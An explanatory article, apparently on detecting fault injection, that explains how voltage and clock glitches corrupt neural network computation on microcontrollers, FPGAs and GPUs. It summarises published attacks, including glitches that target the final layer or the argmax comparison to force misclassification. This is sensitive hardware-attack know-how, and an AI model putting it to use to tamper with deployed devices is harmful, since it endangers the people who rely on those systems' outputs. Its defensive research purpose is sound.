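# Detecting voltage and clock-glitch fault injection during neural network computation

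## What are voltage and clock glitches, and who can cause them?

A chip that runs a neural network needs a steady supply voltage and a regular clock signal. A voltage glitch is a brief change, usually a drop, in the supply voltage. A clock glitch is an added, missing, shortened or shifted pulse in the clock signal. Either one can make the chip store a wrong number during a calculation. Engineers call it fault injection when someone causes a glitch on purpose.

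If the supply voltage of a camera's chip dips for a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second) while the chip is classifying an image, the label can come out wrong even though the image and every number in the model are intact. *A Countermeasure to Glitch-based Fault Injection Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports such an error on a real microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip. The microcontroller received an image of the digit 1 and, running normally, gave the digit 1 a probability of 99.995%. After a glitch, it gave the digit 0 a probability of 100%, so the network's confidence did not reveal the error.

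Other attacks on neural networks leave more evidence than glitches do. Attackers can alter the input, for instance by adding small perturbations to a photograph, but anyone who has kept the altered photograph can run it again and see the same wrong label. *Clock Glitch Fault Attacks on Deep Neural Networks and Their Countermeasures* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this kind of attack with its own. Attackers can also alter the weights, the numbers the network learned in training, while they are in memory, but comparing them with a clean copy will expose the change. According to *Artificial Neural Networks and Fault Injection Attacks* (Tajik and Ganji, 2020), changing a weight requires a fault in the memory, while disturbing the multipliers and adders usually requires a timing fault, such as one caused by a voltage glitch.

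After a brief glitch ends, the same chip will normally classify the same image correctly, and an investigator will find nothing wrong with the model or the input. But a glitch can have lasting effects on devices that keep learning after deployment. In *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026) glitched a microcontroller that was learning by trial and error. Faults during inference, when a model uses what it has already learned, changed the chosen action but not the stored values. Faults during a learning step could cause lasting errors in the stored weights.

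The technique comes from attacks on smart cards and cryptographic chips. Pay-television pirates were using voltage and clock glitches in the 1990s (Askeland, Nikova and Nikov, *Who Watches the Watchers*). In 1997, Dan Boneh, Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton showed that a chip's faulty outputs can reveal its secret keys. According to *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026), an attacker could forge RSA signatures using just one faulty and one correct signature.

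Attackers who glitch a neural network usually want to make it give a wrong answer, not to steal a key. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) points out that an attacker who only wants to stop the device from working has simpler means, such as cutting the power. The most important faults to detect are therefore those that leave the device apparently working as normal.

### Supply, clock, flip-flops and logic

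A digital chip represents 0 and 1 by low and high voltages. Its basic parts are gates, small groups of transistors that combine a few bits into one, for example by giving a 1 only if both inputs are 1. To change its output, a gate has to charge or discharge the wires and transistors connected to it. The supply voltage drives that charging, so a gate works more slowly when the supply is low. Chains of gates can add or multiply. While signals travel through a chain, its output may flip several times before it settles on the right value.

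The clock and the flip-flops together determine when the value is treated as ready. A flip-flop stores one bit. Each time the clock signal rises, the flip-flop copies its input and holds it until the next rise. The logic sits between two rows of flip-flops. The first row supplies the numbers, the logic computes the result, and the second row stores it at the next rise. If the clock rises 100 million times per second, each step has ten nanoseconds. Designers set the clock speed by the critical path, the slowest chain of logic between two flip-flops, because the result must arrive before the next rise to be stored.

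Voltage and clock glitches can both make flip-flops store a value before it has settled, which is called a timing violation. A voltage drop slows the logic, while an early clock pulse shortens the time the logic has to finish.

Undervolting means running a chip below the supply voltage that its clock speed needs, for longer than a glitch lasts. It isn't always an attack, since engineers also experiment with it to save energy. The power that a chip spends on switching grows roughly with the square of the supply voltage, as *Faults That Fortify* (2026) explains for graphics processors. Cutting the voltage by 10% therefore saves about 19% of that power. This saving is one reason so many chips let software adjust their voltage.

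### The arithmetic of a network layer

A neural network consists of layers, and each layer consists of many small units that all do the same kind of sum. A unit takes inputs x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant b (the bias), and passes the total through a simple function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for f replaces negative totals with zero. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. In a classifier, a function called softmax turns the final scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label.

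Image networks rely on convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights across the picture and compute one total at each position. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (Etim, Erol and Szefer, 2026) gives the dimensions of VGG-16, a well-known example. VGG-16's first convolution applies 64 grids of 3 by 3 weights to each of three colour channels, at 224 by 224 positions, which takes about 87 million multiplications. A glitch lasting one clock cycle affects only the few multiplications the chip is doing at that moment.

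What a glitch disrupts depends on the chip. A microcontroller carries out the calculations as a sequence of instructions. The ARM Cortex-M4, a common design in small devices, has an instruction that performs two multiplications and adds both products to a running total, and most of a convolution can be computed with it. A fault in a microcontroller may corrupt a number or make the processor skip an instruction. A GPU (graphics processor) spreads the work over many cores, and a scheduler assigns work to them while the program runs. Tajik and Ganji suggest that this unpredictability may make faults on GPUs harder to aim.

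An FPGA is a chip whose logic designers can reconfigure after manufacture. They connect its thousands of configurable logic blocks and many ready-made multipliers into a circuit for one particular neural network. Most published glitch experiments on hardware built for neural networks used FPGAs, because researchers can put both the network and their own measuring circuits on them. Dedicated accelerators, such as Google's TPU and Apple's Neural Engine, have multipliers and adders that can't be rewired after manufacture.

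Tajik and Ganji expect dedicated accelerators to be about as vulnerable as other chips, because they use the same kind of logic and memory. This inference is reasonable, but it rests on similarity rather than measurements. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) cautions that fault rates measured on FPGA prototypes do not translate directly to packaged accelerators, where the ways of introducing a fault are different.

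### Three routes of access

An attacker with physical access to a device can attach equipment to its circuit board. According to *GlitchLab* (2026), this attacker needs access to the board and its power supply, the ability to run and reset the target operation repeatedly, and some visible response from the device, but does not need source code or debugging access. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a survey for beginners by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), puts the cost of equipment for voltage or clock glitching at between 50 and 600 US dollars. It lists a smart meter, a Starlink satellite terminal and the Nintendo Switch among the products attacked this way.

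Researchers disagree about whether voltage or clock glitching is easier to carry out. Slooff and colleagues consider clock glitching harder because it requires access to the clock distribution network. Lee and colleagues consider it easier because voltage glitching requires direct contact with the supply line and often makes the device stop altogether. The answer probably depends on the chip. Every chip takes its power from outside, but some generate their own clock, so an attacker can't glitch it through an external clock pin.

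Edge devices are cameras, vehicles, robots and other machines that run their neural networks locally. It is realistic to assume that an attacker can get physical access to them, because they stand in public places or belong to the person who may want to tamper with them. The laboratory results make the attack look somewhat easier than it would be in practice. In the experiments of Slooff and colleagues, the device's own software signalled when the targeted function was about to run, which an unmodified product would not do. Lee and colleagues succeeded without such help from the target, so the lack of a signal makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

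The range of tested chips is also narrow. Hommes and colleagues list eighteen entries, including their own work, in which researchers physically induced faults in devices running neural networks. Seven used voltage or clock glitches, four on microcontrollers and three on FPGAs. The other eleven used lasers or electromagnetic pulses, including the only entry that tested a packaged neural network accelerator, Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2. In a data centre, locks and staff keep outsiders away from the board, so physical glitching is mainly a concern if the customer does not trust the operator.

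**Another customer on a shared FPGA.** A cloud provider could place several customers' circuits side by side on one FPGA. The circuits have no data connection, but they share a power network. *SoK* (2020), a survey of shared FPGAs, gives the voltage drop on that network as the sum of IR and L·di/dt. IR is the current times the wiring's resistance, and it lasts as long as the current flows. L·di/dt is the wiring's inductance times the rate at which the current changes, so a sudden jump in current causes a sharp extra dip in voltage. A customer whose circuit abruptly draws a lot of current can therefore lower the voltage for everybody on the chip without touching the hardware.

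*Hacking the Fabric* (2024) describes an experiment in which power-wasting circuits made a neighbouring encryption module produce faulty output. *DeepStrike* (2021) used the same method against a neural network accelerator. The attacker needs permission to load a circuit of their own design onto the same chip as the victim.

At present that second condition is the obstacle. When Etim and colleagues wrote in October 2026, Amazon's cloud still assigned each FPGA to one customer at a time, and they concede that the shared-FPGA threat is "not yet directly realizable" there. AWS's *Announcing the general availability of Amazon EC2 F2.6xlarge* (2025) introduced a smaller rental size, but it still comes with a whole FPGA. Researchers have built systems for sharing FPGAs, and providers have a commercial reason to adopt them, so the experiments are best read as a warning about a possible service.

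Customers do share GPUs. Amazon rents out partitions as small as one-eighth of a GPU, according to AWS's *Announcing general availability of Amazon EC2 G6f instances with fractional GPUs* (2025). But a GPU tenant runs programs on circuits that the manufacturer designed and cannot build a power-wasting circuit, so the FPGA experiments do not show whether a GPU tenant could disturb a neighbour through the power supply.

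**Software control of voltage and frequency.** Modern processors continually adjust their voltage and clock speed to the workload, and software can also change these settings. *V0LTpwn* (2019) was the first to use that control to inject faults on x86 processors, the type in most servers and personal computers. The attack changed the results of calculations even inside SGX, Intel's protected area for sensitive code, and Intel confirmed the finding.

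Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Lightning*, did the same to neural networks on three commodity Nvidia GPUs. Faults at random moments lowered the accuracy of four networks by only 1.9% to 6.8%, and only targeted faults did serious damage. They also observed that the voltage and the frequency can each be within the permitted range and still be a bad match. Checking the two settings separately is therefore not enough for a defender.

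This route requires a great deal of privilege. The attacker in *Lightning* controls the hypervisor, the software that runs customers' virtual machines on a shared server. On an ordinary server, an attacker with that much control could replace the model and would not need glitches. The route matters in confidential computing, where the hardware is supposed to protect a customer from the server's operator. Nvidia offers this on GPUs, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) assumes an adversary who can reach the GPU's configuration through software tools or the server's management controller. The paper's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe its connections.

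*Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) reports that some manufacturers have responded by disabling every software interface for adjusting voltage and frequency. However, closing one interface may leave another open. In *PMFault*, Chen and Oswald (2023) used weaknesses in a server board's management controller to reach the board's voltage regulator, and their undervolting worked despite Intel's countermeasures against the earlier attacks.

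This is the most plausible of the three routes for data centres today, and it also exists on some edge devices. CLKSCREW, a 2017 attack, worked through a phone's power management. *PMFault* and *V0LTpwn* concern general-purpose processors, and the GPUs in *Lightning* included the GeForce GTX 1650, a card for home computers. None of these experiments shows how a current data-centre GPU or a chip like the TPU would respond to such an attack.

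### Four outcomes of an attempt

A monitor is a circuit that measures the voltage, signal delay or shape of the clock signal and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Askeland and colleagues sort every glitch attempt against a chip with such a monitor by whether it caused a fault and whether the alarm went off.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Computation changed** | Detected fault | Miss |
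| **Computation unchanged** | False alarm | No effect |

"Changed" means that the calculation changed, whether or not the label did. If a glitch corrupts one number in an early layer and the network still recognises the image, the attempt counts as a fault, because a voltage or clock monitor cannot predict the label. An alarm over a real glitch that left the calculation unchanged is therefore a false alarm, although the device's owner may want to know about it. False alarms also occur with no attacker present, such as when a chip's own workload pulls its voltage down.

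Crashes are harder to classify under this scheme. Lee and colleagues saw their device continue normally, misclassify, or malfunction. A malfunction without an alarm formally counts as a miss, but the user will usually notice it.

Most attempts have no effect. Liu and colleagues quote a success rate of 1.4% for voltage and clock glitching, but how long an attack takes also depends on how quickly the attacker can repeat it. In their example, an attack that succeeds once in a hundred tries takes ten minutes on average at ten tries a minute, while one that succeeds once in a thousand tries takes one minute at a thousand tries a minute. A monitor that also reacts to the harmless attempts can warn the device before any attempt succeeds, which helps only if the device acts on the warning.

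## How does a glitch make a chip compute a wrong number?

Most glitches do nothing, because designers give every signal more time than it needs. A chip computes a wrong number when a glitch uses up that spare time. The amount of spare time depends on the clock, the supply voltage and the numbers the chip is processing.

### The setup and hold conditions

When the clock rises, the first row of flip-flops takes a moment to put its new values on its outputs. The result of the logic must reach the second row slightly before the next rise, because a flip-flop stores its input reliably only if that input has already been steady for a short while. Engineers call this short while the setup time. Askeland and colleagues put the requirement as an inequality:

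clock period > output delay of the flip-flop + logic delay + setup time

This is the setup condition. The logic delay is the delay of the critical path, which is the slowest path through the logic. An early clock pulse shortens the clock period on the left side, and a voltage drop increases the logic delay on the right side.

An extra clock pulse can break the setup condition twice. If the clock normally rises every 10 nanoseconds (ns) and an extra rise comes after 6 ns, the logic gets one cycle of 6 ns and then one of 4 ns.

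The hold condition requires the flip-flop's input to stay steady for a short time after the clock rises. The first row sends out new values at that same rise. If they pass quickly through a very short chain of logic, they can replace the old result before the second row has stored it. *Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor with End-to-End Design Automation* (He, Su and Yang, 2025) explains that moving a clock edge forward tends to break the setup condition, while moving it backward tends to break the hold condition. A voltage drop is unlikely to break the hold condition, because it slows the new values down too.

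### How much a voltage drop slows the logic

The charge that a gate has to move to change its output is proportional to the supply voltage V. The current that moves the charge depends on how far V lies above the threshold voltage Vt, at which a transistor starts to conduct. In the simplest model, the current grows with the square of that difference. Dividing the charge by the current gives the delay:

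delay ∝ V / (V − Vt)²

When V falls, there is a little less charge to move but much less current to move it, so the gate slows down. (The same relation lets a defender use the travel time through a delay line as a measure of voltage.)

For example, a chip might have a threshold voltage of 0.4 V and a 10 ns clock period. At its normal supply of 1.0 V, the critical path takes 7 ns and the flip-flops add 0.5 ns for output delay and setup time, which leaves 2.5 ns to spare. At 0.9 V, the logic takes about 1.3 times as long, but the total is about 9.6 ns and the result is still correct. At 0.8 V, the logic takes 1.8 times as long, the total rises to about 13.1 ns, and the flip-flops store a value that has not settled. Errors start below about 0.88 V. The chip also fails at 1.0 V if a clock glitch shortens one cycle to 6 ns, because the signal needs 7.5 ns. The example keeps the 0.5 ns fixed for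 simplicity, although flip-flops also slow down at low voltage.

Modern transistors are less sensitive to voltage than this formula implies. In a short transistor, the electric field is so strong that the charge carriers reach a top speed, and extra voltage then adds less current. Sakurai and Newton (1990), in *Alpha-Power Law MOSFET Model and its Applications to CMOS Inverter Delay*, replaced the exponent 2 with a variable, α, which falls towards 1 as transistors get shorter. For transistors about one micrometre long, they measured an α of 1.2 for one of the two transistor types in a gate and 1.5 for the other. Im, Song and colleagues (2002), in *Physical Insight Into Fractional Power Dependence of Saturation Current on Gate Voltage*, gave about 1.3 for the advanced transistors of their time. The table applies both the exponent of 2 and this lower one to the example.

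| Supply voltage | Time available | Time needed, exponent 2 | Time needed, exponent 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 V | 10 ns | 7.5 ns | 7.5 ns |
| 0.9 V | 10 ns | 9.6 ns | 8.5 ns |
| 0.8 V | 10 ns | 13.1 ns | 10.0 ns |
| 1.0 V, one short cycle | 6 ns | 7.5 ns | 7.5 ns |

With the lower exponent, the chip is right at its limit at 0.8 V, where the simple formula predicts a clear failure. The gap between the supply voltage and the threshold voltage also matters a lot. *Ring Oscillator Physical Unclonable Function with Multi Level Supply Voltages* (2012) fitted an exponent of 1.54 and a threshold of 0.6 V to a simulated 90-nanometre process. With those values, a 10% drop from 1.2 V slows the logic by about 27%, nearly as much as the square law predicts for a 10% drop in the example.

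Sakurai and Newton warn that their model does not describe transistors well near the threshold voltage, where some engineers now want to run accelerators to save energy. In *Adapting DNNs to Embrace Voltage Scaling Induced Errors via Accumulation-Aware Quantization*, Maras, Chaidos and colleagues (2026) simulated an array of multipliers in a 2-nanometre process. The array could run at 2.8 GHz at 0.9 V, 2.1 GHz at 0.7 V, 1.3 GHz at 0.5 V and 0.6 GHz at 0.4 V. Going from 0.9 V to 0.7 V lengthened the shortest safe clock cycle by a third, while going from 0.5 V to 0.4 V more than doubled it. A drop of a tenth of a volt is therefore much more dangerous to a chip that already runs at low voltage.

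Real chips can have a wide safety margin below their normal supply voltage. In *An Experimental Study of Reduced-Voltage Operation in Modern FPGAs*, Salami, Onural and colleagues (2020) lowered the supply voltage of three identical FPGA boards running image classifiers from the normal 850 millivolts (mV). On average, the networks kept their accuracy down to 570 mV, and the chips stopped responding at 540 mV. Within those last 30 mV, the highest clock speed that preserved accuracy fell from 333 to 200 MHz, so the chip needed about 5 ns per cycle instead of 3 ns.

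A voltage glitch on such a chip would have to lower the supply voltage by about a third before the network lost accuracy, and a slightly deeper one might stop the chip. This estimate is rough because the experiment used steady undervolting, and a chip may survive a short dip to a voltage at which it could not keep running. Faults also start at different voltages on different chips of the same model. The lowest safe voltage differed by 31 mV among the three boards, which is about the gap between the first loss of accuracy and a crash. At the same low voltage, a warmer chip made fewer errors.

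### Which wrong number the chip stores

During a timing violation, a flip-flop may store the old value or an intermediate value that the logic produces before it settles to the correct one.

Adding 127 and 1 shows what these passing values can look like. In binary, the sum is 01111111 + 00000001 = 10000000. A simple adder works from right to left, as in addition on paper, and each column passes its carry to the next. If both inputs were zero beforehand, the adder's output goes through 126, 124, 120, 112, 96, 64 and 0 before it reaches 128. If the clock rises just before the last carry arrives, the flip-flops store 0. The same adder would get 64 + 1 right with the same clock timing, because that sum needs no carry.

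*Energy Efficient Near-Threshold Voltage Massive MIMO Computing* (2026) simulated an eight-bit adder of this kind at low voltage. The adder's highest bit was more sensitive than its lowest, because the highest bit depends on carries passing through all the earlier columns. Accelerators generally use faster adders, but their highest bits still tend to settle late.

Earlier data can also affect the result. *Machine Learning Attack and Defense on Voltage Over-scaling-based Lightweight Authentication* (2018) describes a small adder in which a late signal corrupts one result and, a cycle later, the next one too. If an input changes almost exactly when the clock rises, the flip-flop can hover between 0 and 1 before settling on either, so two identical glitches during the same calculation may give different results.

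Neural networks often produce long carries. A unit adds positive and negative products, so its running total can cross zero many times. Chips usually represent negative numbers with 1s in all the upper bits, so a small step across zero can flip most of the bits. In eight bits, adding 3 to −1 changes 11111111 to 00000010, flipping seven of the eight bits. *READ* (2023) found that the rates of timing errors and sign changes rose closely together across several multiplier units and convolutional layers, and attributed most of the errors to sign changes.

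Errors in the highest bits are also the largest. Maras and colleagues simulated 24-bit running totals at 0.5 V with a clock that was too fast, and nearly all the errors fell in the seven highest bits. An error there changes the total by at least 131,072, eight times the largest product of two 8-bit numbers. When they included manufacturing differences between transistors, errors appeared as low as the twelfth bit. Using 4-bit instead of 8-bit numbers hardly changed the probability of an error, because the upper bits of the total switch either way.

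Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026) also found more errors in the higher bits when they simulated a 22-nanometre accelerator in *CREATE*. They say the pattern agrees with earlier measurements on chips. It is therefore unlikely to be specific to one simulated process.

### Why multiplier blocks often fail first

Multiplication needs long chains of logic. To multiply two 8-bit numbers, a basic circuit makes eight shifted copies of one number, keeps or drops each according to the matching bit of the other number, and adds up the copies it keeps. An accelerator then adds the product to a running total. In the array that Maras and colleagues simulated, the critical path ran through the adder for the running total. Signals between neighbouring units, and between the memory and the array, arrived with more time to spare.

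On FPGAs, designers often run the ready-made multiplier blocks at twice the clock speed of the configurable logic around them, because the blocks can run faster. This makes the timing even tighter. In the accelerator that Salami and colleagues tested, the multiplier blocks ran at 666 MHz and the rest at 333 MHz, so a block had 1.5 ns per cycle instead of 3 ns. If a clock edge comes half a nanosecond early, the multiplier block loses a third of its cycle, while the slower logic loses a sixth.

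A voltage drop slows most paths by a similar percentage, so it causes errors first in the paths with the least spare time relative to their clock cycle. Doubling the clock speed uses up that spare time, and *DeepStrike* gives this as one reason layers that run on multiplier blocks are more vulnerable.

An accelerator's repetitive work adds to the risk. Maras and colleagues point out that every unit in an array of multipliers repeats the same kind of step, and that the slowest path is in regular use. A general-purpose processor may use its slowest path only during rare sequences of instructions, so a short glitch will often miss it.

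Multiplier blocks are not always the weakest part, because a designer can give them a slower clock. The on-chip memory and the logic also had separate supply lines on the boards Salami and colleagues used, so a voltage drop on one line would not necessarily reach the other.

### Faults in memory and in instructions

Low voltage can corrupt memory even when no signal arrives late. An on-chip memory cell stores its bit as a pair of opposite voltages. Xie and colleagues explain that a lower supply voltage reduces the cell's margin against electrical noise, so the bit can flip.

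These memory faults are more predictable than arithmetic ones. According to *On the Resilience of Deep Learning for Reduced-voltage FPGAs* (2020), they usually stay in the same places on a given chip at a given voltage, and the fault rate remains below 0.1% even at the lowest voltage the chip can run at. Salami, Unsal and Cristal Kestelman (2019), in *Evaluating Built-in ECC of FPGA on-chip Memories*, found that the memory's built-in error correction could repair more than 90% of the faults and detect another 7%.

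Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each number. It does not protect against faults in the multipliers. When a multiplier produces a wrong product, the memory calculates the check bits from that wrong product, so they match and no error is detected.

A fault during a memory read can send the multiplier a wrong copy of a weight without changing the stored weight. The damage depends on how long the chip uses that copy. In the accelerator that Xie and colleagues describe, each unit holds one weight and multiplies many inputs by it, so one wrong read would corrupt every product until the unit loaded its next weight. A wrong addition would corrupt only one total.

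On a microcontroller, a glitch can also corrupt the program. The processor takes several clock cycles to fetch each instruction as a string of bits, decode it and carry it out, and a timing violation can occur at any of these stages. Researchers have seen both clock and voltage glitches make microcontrollers skip instructions. *Formal verification of a software countermeasure against instruction skip attacks* (2014) treats a skip as a special case of replacing one instruction with another. If the corrupted bits happen to form an instruction that changes nothing important, the effect is the same as if the processor had skipped the original.

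Malik, Mihir and Aysu (2025), in *CRAFT*, traced such faults through an open-source processor running a digit-recognition network. The clock rose before an instruction had passed completely through a decoding circuit, so the next stage received the wrong bits. Some of the resulting instructions were illegal. The processor raised an error flag for these, but it continued to the next instruction because the program had no routine to handle the error. Other corrupted instructions looked valid. An instruction that should have loaded a number from memory delivered zero or a partly wrong number without raising an error flag. A corrupted jump could send the program to the wrong address.

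Malik and colleagues simulated 9,248 combinations of glitch, instruction and processor stage, of which 248 caused a skipped instruction, a corrupted result or a wrong jump. Load and jump instructions accounted for almost two-thirds of these serious faults. When the researchers repeated the tests on an FPGA, the skips and silent faults appeared there too. In one case, however, the real processor loaded a different number where the simulation had predicted a zero. The simulation thus predicted the kind of fault better than the exact value.

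The consequences of an instruction fault vary more than those of an arithmetic fault. If an ARM Cortex-M4 skips one multiply-and-add instruction, the total is missing two products, which may not change the answer. A wrong jump could skip the rest of a layer, or crash the program, which the user would probably notice.

### From voltage drop to lower accuracy

*DeepStrike* examined how a voltage drop affects the multiplier blocks and, through them, the network's accuracy. The network was LeNet-5, which has two convolutional layers, a pooling layer that shrinks the image, and two fully connected layers, in which each unit takes input from the whole previous layer. It ran on a small FPGA board and used 8-bit numbers. Without interference, it recognised 96.17% of the handwritten digits in the test set.

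In a separate test of the multiplier blocks, the researchers supplied 10,000 random inputs, briefly lowered the voltage and checked the results. Some wrong outputs were stale, meaning that the block delivered the correct result for the previous input because it had not finished the new calculation when the clock rose. Others showed no obvious pattern, and these the researchers called random. They need not be strictly random, since the passing values in the 127 + 1 example would also look arbitrary to someone who saw only the stored number. Under the strongest disturbance, nearly every output was wrong. The paper gives fault rates for different strengths of disturbance but not for different voltages, so they can't be compared directly with the undervolting results of Salami, Onural and colleagues.

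The researchers then disturbed LeNet-5 one layer at a time. Accuracy fell the most, by 14 percentage points to about 82%, when thousands of voltage dips hit the second convolutional layer. That layer is larger than the first and takes longer to run, so there was time for more dips. Dips at random moments throughout the whole calculation reduced accuracy less.

Running time can't be the only factor, because the first fully connected layer ran longest but was affected much less. *DeepStrike* explains this partly by the small effect that stale results can have on a long sum. If a unit should add the products 3, −2, 5 and 1, the correct result is 7. If every product arrives one cycle late and the block's previous result was 2, the unit adds 2, 3, −2 and 5 and gets 8. The stale 2 is included and the final 1 is lost, but the other products still count. In a sum of several hundred products, the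 difference would usually be small. A random fault can cause a much larger error, since it may change one of the highest bits. The paper's other reason is that convolutional layers involve many more multiplications, and so more opportunities for random faults.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. Convolutional layers also sum many products, so they should absorb stale results in the same way. And the researchers identified the two kinds of fault when testing the multiplier blocks, not in the layers whose accuracy they compared.

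*DeepStrike* is an early result on a small network, and the 14-point drop in accuracy does not show how bad the worst case could be. When Maras and colleagues put simulated timing errors into ResNet-50, a much larger image network, its accuracy fell to zero even when only one multiplier unit was faulty. However, those errors recurred throughout the calculation, while the voltage dips in *DeepStrike* were brief. LeNet-5's design also gave it some protection. Its units passed their totals through the hyperbolic tangent function, which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1, so even an enormous error in a total could change the unit's output by no more than 2. Networks that only replace negative totals with zero do not limit large positive errors in this way.

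## When does a wrong number change the network's answer?

A classifier's label depends only on which of its final scores is highest. An earlier error changes the label only if it alters those scores enough to make a different one the highest. Most errors shrink or vanish before reaching the scores, but errors in the last layer or in the comparison of the scores affect the label directly.

### How errors fade between layers

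Ordoñez and Yang explain in *Derailed* why convolutional layers hide many errors. A convolution usually passes its totals through ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. If the correct total is −40 and a glitch turns it into −15, ReLU gives zero either way, so the error disappears. If the correct total is 12 and the glitch turns it into −500, ReLU again gives zero, so the next layer receives an error of 12 instead of 512. Large positive errors still get through. If a total should be −40 but comes out as 900, ReLU leaves the 900 unchanged.

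A pooling layer often follows. Max pooling divides the outputs into small squares and keeps only the largest value in each. In a square with the values 3, 8, 20 and 5, an error that turns the 8 into 15 disappears, because 20 is still the largest. An error that turns the 8 into 90 replaces the correct 20. Average pooling passes on a fraction of every error. ResNet50 averages the 49 positions of each map before its last layer, so an error of 98 at one position becomes an error of 2.

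Adding many products together also dilutes errors. In a convolution with 3 by 3 grids of weights over 64 input channels, each total contains 576 products. If one input is off by 20 and its weight is 0.05, the total is off by 1. But the error also spreads, because the same input goes into the totals at nine neighbouring positions of every output map. With 128 output maps, one wrong input makes 1,152 totals slightly wrong. Networks repeat convolution, ReLU and pooling several times, and Ordoñez and Yang argue that each repetition makes the error more likely to disperse.

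Number formats can also limit the damage. An accelerator that works with 8-bit numbers must convert each total back to eight bits before the next layer, and usually caps the result at 127. A running total that is off by 131,072, as in the errors Maras and colleagues simulated, would then reach the next layer as 127 at most.

The last fully connected layer computes one score per class. No ReLU, pooling or further sum follows it, and softmax does not change the order of the scores.

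### An example with three scores

Suppose a network that recognises road signs gives a photograph 62 points for "stop", 55 for "speed limit" and 20 for "yield". The label is "stop", with a lead of 7 points over "speed limit" and 42 over "yield". A fault moves the label to another class if

error in the other class's score − error in the leading score > lead

| Fault | Stop | Speed limit | Yield | Label |
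|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 55 | 20 | Stop |
| Speed limit +5 | 62 | 60 | 20 | Stop |
| Speed limit +10 | 62 | 65 | 20 | Speed limit |
| Stop −10 | 52 | 55 | 20 | Speed limit |
| Yield −64 | 62 | 55 | −44 | Stop |
| Yield +64 | 62 | 55 | 84 | Yield |
| All three −30 | 32 | 25 | −10 | Stop |

Whether an error changes the answer depends on its direction as well as its size. Adding 64 to the score for "yield" makes it the highest, but subtracting 64 changes nothing because "yield" already had a lower score than the winning answer. Flipping a single bit can add 64, turning 20 (00010100 in binary) into 84 (01010100). An error that shifts all the scores equally doesn't change the answer.

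The wrong answer can also get a higher probability than the right one originally had. If the scores are divided by ten before softmax, "stop" originally has a probability of 66%, and "yield" has 86% after the last bit flip.

Small devices often skip softmax and use argmax, which simply picks the class with the highest score. The chip goes through the scores in order and stores the best class so far. Suppose the scores are 55 for "speed limit", 62 for "stop" and 20 for "yield". The chip first stores "speed limit", replaces it with "stop", and keeps "stop" because 20 is lower than 62. If a glitch corrupts the comparison of 55 with 62, the chip keeps "speed limit" and outputs it, although all three scores are correct. Softmax is also a possible target, as Lee and colleagues showed by disturbing it on a microcontroller.

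### Clock glitches on image accelerators

An attacker who causes enough errors in the convolutional layers can change the network's answer. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Imperceptible misclassification attack on deep learning accelerator by glitch injection*, disturbed the clock of an FPGA accelerator while it ran nine networks that classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. When glitches hit 10% of the clock cycles used for the computation, eight of the nine networks misclassified over 98% of the images. The researchers used no knowledge of the networks in this attack. When they used details of ResNet50 and the input images, they made that network misclassify every test image with glitches in at most 1.7% of the cycles.

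A tenth of the cycles can contain millions of multiplications, so it isn't surprising that ReLU and pooling could not hide the errors. Ordoñez and Yang needed to disturb far fewer cycles. They ran ResNet50, MobileNetV2 and InceptionV1 with 8-bit numbers on the DPU, AMD's accelerator design for its FPGAs. Each run contained a single 4 ns glitch, or two cycles of the multipliers' clock, and they varied its timing over thousands of runs to cover the whole calculation. When the glitch came at the most damaging moment, accuracy on 300 images fell to 10% for ResNet50, 15% for MobileNetV2 and 20% for InceptionV1.

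In all three networks, glitches did the most harm while the chip was computing the last layer. The accelerator's size also helps explain how a glitch of two cycles could do so much damage. The DPU can carry out up to 4,096 operations per cycle, so a short glitch can spoil many numbers at once.

Ordoñez and Yang could also steer the answers toward a chosen group of classes, though not to a single label. With a glitch of about 20 ns, they moved 93% of the images into the group on ResNet50, 92% on MobileNetV2 and 81% on InceptionV1. The group contained up to 16 classes, because the accelerator computes that many scores at the same time. Sixteen classes out of 1,000 would normally receive about 1.6% of the labels. The glitches raised some scores and lowered others, but as in the road sign example, mainly the increases changed the label.

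In *Precision Strike*, Malik, Aydin and Aysu (2025) glitched the next step of the calculation, the argmax comparison, in a network that recognised handwritten digits on an FPGA. A single clock glitch made the chip skip one chosen class, so images of that digit received some other label in 80% to 87% of attempts. The other digits were unaffected. The attack is "targeted" in that the attacker chooses which digit is mislabelled, but not which label it receives.

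*Precision Strike* also reports that accuracy falls from 94.7% to between 7.7% and 14.7%. These figures are exactly 94.7 minus 87 and 94.7 minus 80, so they evidently describe the attacked class alone. If one of the ten digits is misclassified this often and the others are unaffected, overall accuracy drops only to about 86%. An operator looking at average accuracy could easily mistake that drop for ordinary wear or a harder batch of images.

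These three experiments show what a precise glitch can do, but not how easily an outsider could produce one. Hommes and colleagues point out that all three assume an attacker who has access to the hardware design and can modify the chip's internal clock. In *Derailed*, the glitch circuit sat on the same FPGA as the accelerator, and the accelerator signalled the start of each calculation.

The most sensitive layer also differs between experiments. *DeepStrike* did the most damage in a convolutional layer, but it used thousands of voltage dips, so a layer that ran longer took more hits. With one glitch per run, as in *Derailed*, a layer's running time matters much less. In an experiment by Etim and Szefer (2025), described by Hommes and colleagues, voltage glitches on a microcontroller caused more misclassifications in early layers than in late ones. Such a glitch can make the program skip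 instructions, so the result depends on the code as well as the layer's position. The last layer is a weak point on accelerators like the DPU, but a defender can't assume it is the only one.

### Why another accelerator kept its accuracy

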